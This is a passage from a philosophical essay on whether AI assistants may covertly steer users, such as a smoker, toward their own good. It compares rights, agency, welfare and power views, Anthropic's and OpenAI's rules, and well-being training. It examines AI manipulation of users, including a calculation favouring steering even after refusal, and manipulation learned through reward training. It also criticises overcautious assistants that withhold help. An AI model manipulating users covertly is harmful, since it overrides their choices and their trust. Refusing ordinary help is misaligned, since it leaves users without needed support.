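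On the rights view, a company might change the verdict on secret steering by changing its terms of service. If the terms let the assistant use anything the woman tells it in order to improve her health, her complaint about its use of her daughter looks much weaker, even though she may never have read the clause. Gibert could reply that users don't waive a right by accepting a clause nobody reads. That seems right, but the rights view then can't give a developer much guidance without an account of what real consent involves.

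### Agreeing in advance to be steered

Consent matters on all four views, but for different reasons. On the rights view, the woman waives a right by agreeing, so messages that stay within the terms she agreed to infringe no right, even if they turn out badly.

Her agreement counts for less on the agency view, whose defenders care whether she is acting on her own reasons at the time. Signing a form in March does not make an exaggerated fear in June any more accurate. Some of them could still accept the arrangement. Renzo objects that a manipulator imposes an end on his target, but here she chose the end and let the assistant choose the means. On Noggle's account, however, the assistant still leads her into a mistake, so her consent may help justify the messages without removing what is wrong with them.

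A welfarist treats consent only as evidence of what is good for the person. In the job example, the assistant is 95% sure that leaving would be good for her. Suppose it asks permission to steer her covertly, and that people agree 80% of the time when the assistant is right about them and 40% of the time when it is wrong. If she agrees, the chance that it is right rises to 0.76 / 0.78, or about 97%. If she refuses, it falls to 0.19 / 0.22, or about 86%.

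With the earlier payoffs, covert steering did more good than open persuasion above about 85.7%, or above 96.4% once lost trust counted. Her agreement is therefore enough to make steering the better choice even when lost trust is counted. But if the assistant could be sure that she would never find out, steering would still be slightly better by this calculation even after she had refused. Most people would find that outrageous, and it is probably the clearest practical difference between treating consent as evidence and treating it as permission.

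An agreement like "Help me live better by whatever works" is too vague to cover much, because the user can't foresee what she is allowing. But she doesn't need to approve each message. People who join a blinded drug trial agree not to know which pill they are getting, and their consent is still valid because they know what the possible pills are and why nobody will tell them which one they have.

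A comparable agreement for the smoker would name the goal, the kinds of method and the information the assistant may use. It might let the assistant send her true but frightening messages about smoking for three months, at times of the assistant's choosing, drawing on what she has said about her daughter. It should also rule out anything she would be surprised to find included, such as messages to her husband. The closer the subject comes to what she values, the more detailed the agreement should be. If Cholbi's ranking of paternalistic wrongs is right, a brief agreement might be enough for cigarettes, but almost no general agreement would cover her career.

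In Homer's story, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. The smoker similarly tells her assistant, "Do not let me talk you out of this." At eleven one night she tells it to stop, and the assistant has to decide whether to let her take back her earlier instruction.

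The crew had good reason to obey Ulysses's earlier order. He had correctly predicted the particular condition that would distort his judgement, and it would end once the ship had passed the island. A craving for a cigarette is similar, and the woman can describe it in advance. But she might also want the messages to stop because they are giving her panic attacks, which she didn't foresee. If the assistant treated every objection as a symptom of craving, she would have no way to tell it that it was wrong.

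Longer commitments are harder to justify enforcing. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian who will inherit land and wants to give it to the peasants, but fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to. When he does ask, in middle age, it is because he has changed his mind, not because of a passing craving, and it is hard to say why the young man's wishes should override the older man's. If the lawyer who left to run a guesthouse had told her assistant never to let her go back to law, the assistant would face the same problem if she later wanted to return.

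A delay handles many of these cases. The woman could agree that an ordinary request to stop takes effect at noon the next day, when the craving has probably passed, and that any sign of serious distress stops the messages at once. This also partly meets Pettit's concern about power, because she would get control back on terms she had set. Her original request should entitle the assistant only to carry on as agreed. Ulysses asked for tighter ropes, but "do not let me talk you out of this" does not obviously permit an assistant to find more powerful ways of frightening her.

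Some methods clearly lose force when their target knows about them. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who had read a chatbot's instructions moved about half as far as people who had not. However, a developer can disclose the kind of method before it starts, label each message as it arrives, or share the full record afterwards. Labelling each message is likely to weaken the method most. Telling the user beforehand that some messages will be timed for their effect weakens it less, because she won't know which ones. Letting her read the record at the end of each month weakens it even less.

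If the assistant predicts that she would cancel the service after reading the record, it is probably doing something she didn't agree to. It should then tell her what it is doing, even if the messages are working.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Two leading AI companies publish rules for how their models should influence people. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have. The version published in January 2026 says Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. Claude may appeal to emotion if the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it should not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. This is close to the agency view, especially Noggle's idea that emotions should fit the facts. These rules would forbid the late-night messages but permit the photographs of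 the daughter, at least if they reminded the woman of a real reason without exaggerating the danger.

Anthropic also treated it as a warning sign if Claude would not be comfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, or expected them to be upset if they found out. This is nearly the same as Dowding and Oprea's disclosure test. Covert steering that the woman agreed to in advance might pass it, since she already knows roughly what is going on, but the steering would still have to avoid exploiting her tiredness. Anthropic asked Claude to give weight to people's long-term flourishing, as a welfarist would, but also described paternalism and moralising as disrespectful, which is the objection that paternalism insults people.

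Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, but thinks rules make most sense where errors would be serious or where there is reason to doubt that individual judgement is robust enough. Hare defended firm principles on much the same grounds, so a welfarist could accept the limits on manipulation without thinking that manipulation wrongs anyone.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company revised on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises it around five values. One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

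The passage on paternalism is more specific. OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz's 2026 blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*), because such a model substitutes its own judgement for the person's. This is almost Shiffrin's definition of paternalism. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that he might regret it and help him think. But it should not treat its prediction of what he would decide as a decision he has already made. The same principle counts against secret steering. Even if an assistant were nearly certain that the smoker would be grateful, it could not treat her future gratitude as consent.

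The older text, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), also drew a red line against using the company's models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. Mowshowitz reports that the red lines have not changed. They fit the agency and power views because they restrict what people do with the models, whether or not anyone ends up worse off.

The power view also helps explain OpenAI's position on benefiting humanity. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says this is the company's own goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its idea of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions for everyone. But OpenAI still writes the only instructions that nobody lower in its chain of command can override. On Pettit's view, it therefore still has the power to restrict people's options, even if it has published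 a promise not to.

Published rules at least let outsiders compare a model's conduct with what the company said it wanted, and both companies admit that the two can differ. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the models it has released "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. The smoker's case is a difficult one. Nearly everyone would let a model mention the risks of smoking once, but the rules help much less in deciding whether it should bring them up again in the second year.

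European law is less strict than Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules in one respect. The AI Act bans manipulative techniques only when they involve significant harm. Secret steering that got the woman to quit would probably fall outside the ban, like the stop-smoking chatbot in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, whereas both companies' rules seem to forbid such steering. Requiring significant harm is a defensible starting point for a ban meant to prevent it, but a developer can't infer from the ban's limits that the design wrongs nobody.

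### Training models for long-term well-being

The companies' rules mostly restrict how a model may influence people. Some researchers also want to train models to make people's lives go better. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should offer at least one opt-in mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being. They argue that training on people's comparisons of replies rewards replies that please them immediately. Suppose a user keeps asking whether a love interest's silence means anything. Telling the user not to overthink it may be a good reply each time, but over several weeks it can delay an honest look at the relationship. Testing replies one at a time wouldn't reveal this problem.

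In the proposed mode, the user chooses the AI's role. A concierge does what she asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with her, and a coach challenges her. When the coach disagrees, it briefly explains why, using her stated goals or the evidence, and she can overrule it or switch roles. Anderson and colleagues offer this freedom as their answer to the charge of paternalism. They concede that this answer is incomplete, because defaults and labels can still steer people, and they want auditors to examine those too.

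This is close to open steering, except that the user has to turn it on, which makes it easier to defend on both the rights view and the power view. But because she can overrule the coach at any moment, it would not work for a Ulysses request. A user who wanted to bind herself would need a version that delayed some of her overrides.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, propose a broader programme. They argue that a system can avoid every known kind of harm and still do little to help anyone flourish. They compare AI safety research to psychology before it began to study well-being as well as mental illness. They answer the charge of paternalism by distinguishing "consented guidance", where users have given the system permission to help them act on their own deeper aims, from "technocratic imposition",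 where somebody else defines or enforces those aims.

Secret steering falls between the two. The smoker set the goal herself but never authorised the help. The distinction also concerns who chooses the goal more than how the system pursues it, so covert steering that she agreed to in advance could count as consented guidance even if it worked by exaggerating her fears. Laukkonen and colleagues separately warn against steering people in opaque ways. They also want many legitimate centres of oversight, so that no single company decides what flourishing is, which answers part of the objection from the power view.

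Cass Sunstein has defended a milder kind of paternalistic AI. His "choice engines" would help people choose products such as cars or appliances by correcting for missing information and a tendency to neglect future costs. To limit the paternalism, he insists on a high degree of freedom of choice, since people care about different things. He also warns that self-interested companies could use these tools to exploit the same weaknesses the tools are supposed to correct.

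Whichever of these answers developers accept, a model they reward for good outcomes may learn to manipulate people. Anderson and colleagues suggest measuring, among other things, whether users later feel less regret. An AI can reduce regret by giving better advice, but also by talking people out of regretting what they did, as the guesthouse owner's assistant might. Training reinforces either method if it earns the reward. Klenk describes a similar problem with software that tests versions of a web page and automatically adopts the one that sells most. That page may well trick customers even if nobody intended it to.

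By Klenk's standard, a coach could be manipulative even if the user chose it and it explained itself politely. Anderson and colleagues want developers to set explicit limits on manipulation during training and to treat truthfulness as a separate target. The proposal of theirs that is easiest to carry out might serve the agency view better. Developers would score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to see another person's perspective, or keeping emotional support separate from agreement. This scoring rewards how the AI helps, whatever the user then decides. A welfarist would find it less satisfactory, because researchers would first have to show that such replies lead to better lives.

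Even good steering may harm users in a way they don't notice. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, warns that people who routinely rely on persuasive systems may become worse at judging for themselves. If the smoker's assistant gets her to quit, then to diet and go to bed by eleven, each change may be good for her, but after several years she may have had very little practice at changing anything on her own. Both welfarists and defenders of the agency view have reason to measure whether steering has this effect.

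### When an assistant is too careful

A developer worried about all these objections might choose the answer-only design. Anderson and colleagues think many current assistants already lean that way. These assistants treat respect for autonomy as doing what the user's prompt asks, so they avoid unsolicited advice and hedge when moral guidance becomes uncomfortable. This works badly for the smoker, who may never ask, because part of putting off quitting is putting off thinking about it.

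Suppose a million smokers use the assistant, and raising the subject once, honestly, would lead an extra 1% of them to quit. An answer-only assistant would then leave 10,000 people smoking who would otherwise have quit. Its silence would have very little moral benefit, because one honest remark wrongs nobody on any of the four views. But repeated remarks can turn into nagging, and heavy-handed guidance often makes people resist. An assistant could mention smoking once, ask whether the user wants to hear more, and accept a no until something important changes, such as a new cough.

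An assistant can harm a user in trouble by saying nothing about it. Anderson and colleagues cite press reports of chatbots that kept up the same enthusiastic tone after people said they were losing sleep or becoming distressed. They think a chatbot should slow down, point out the pattern and ask whether the user wants a different kind of help before it suggests anything stronger. An assistant that never raises a subject itself could not do this.

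Anthropic and OpenAI both recognise the danger in their rules. Anthropic told Claude in its January 2026 text that failing to help has real downsides and is not automatically the safe choice. OpenAI writes, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that a model which follows instructions only literally fails to use its abilities "where they are most needed".

An assistant can refuse to steer the woman secretly and still help her quit smoking. A welfarist might say that the refusal withholds help, but that would be true only if the sole alternative were silence. If the assistant expects late-night messages to succeed where evidence has failed, it can tell her so and offer to send them until a set date. Many smokers in her position would accept. If she declines, it can ask again when she next says she wants to quit.
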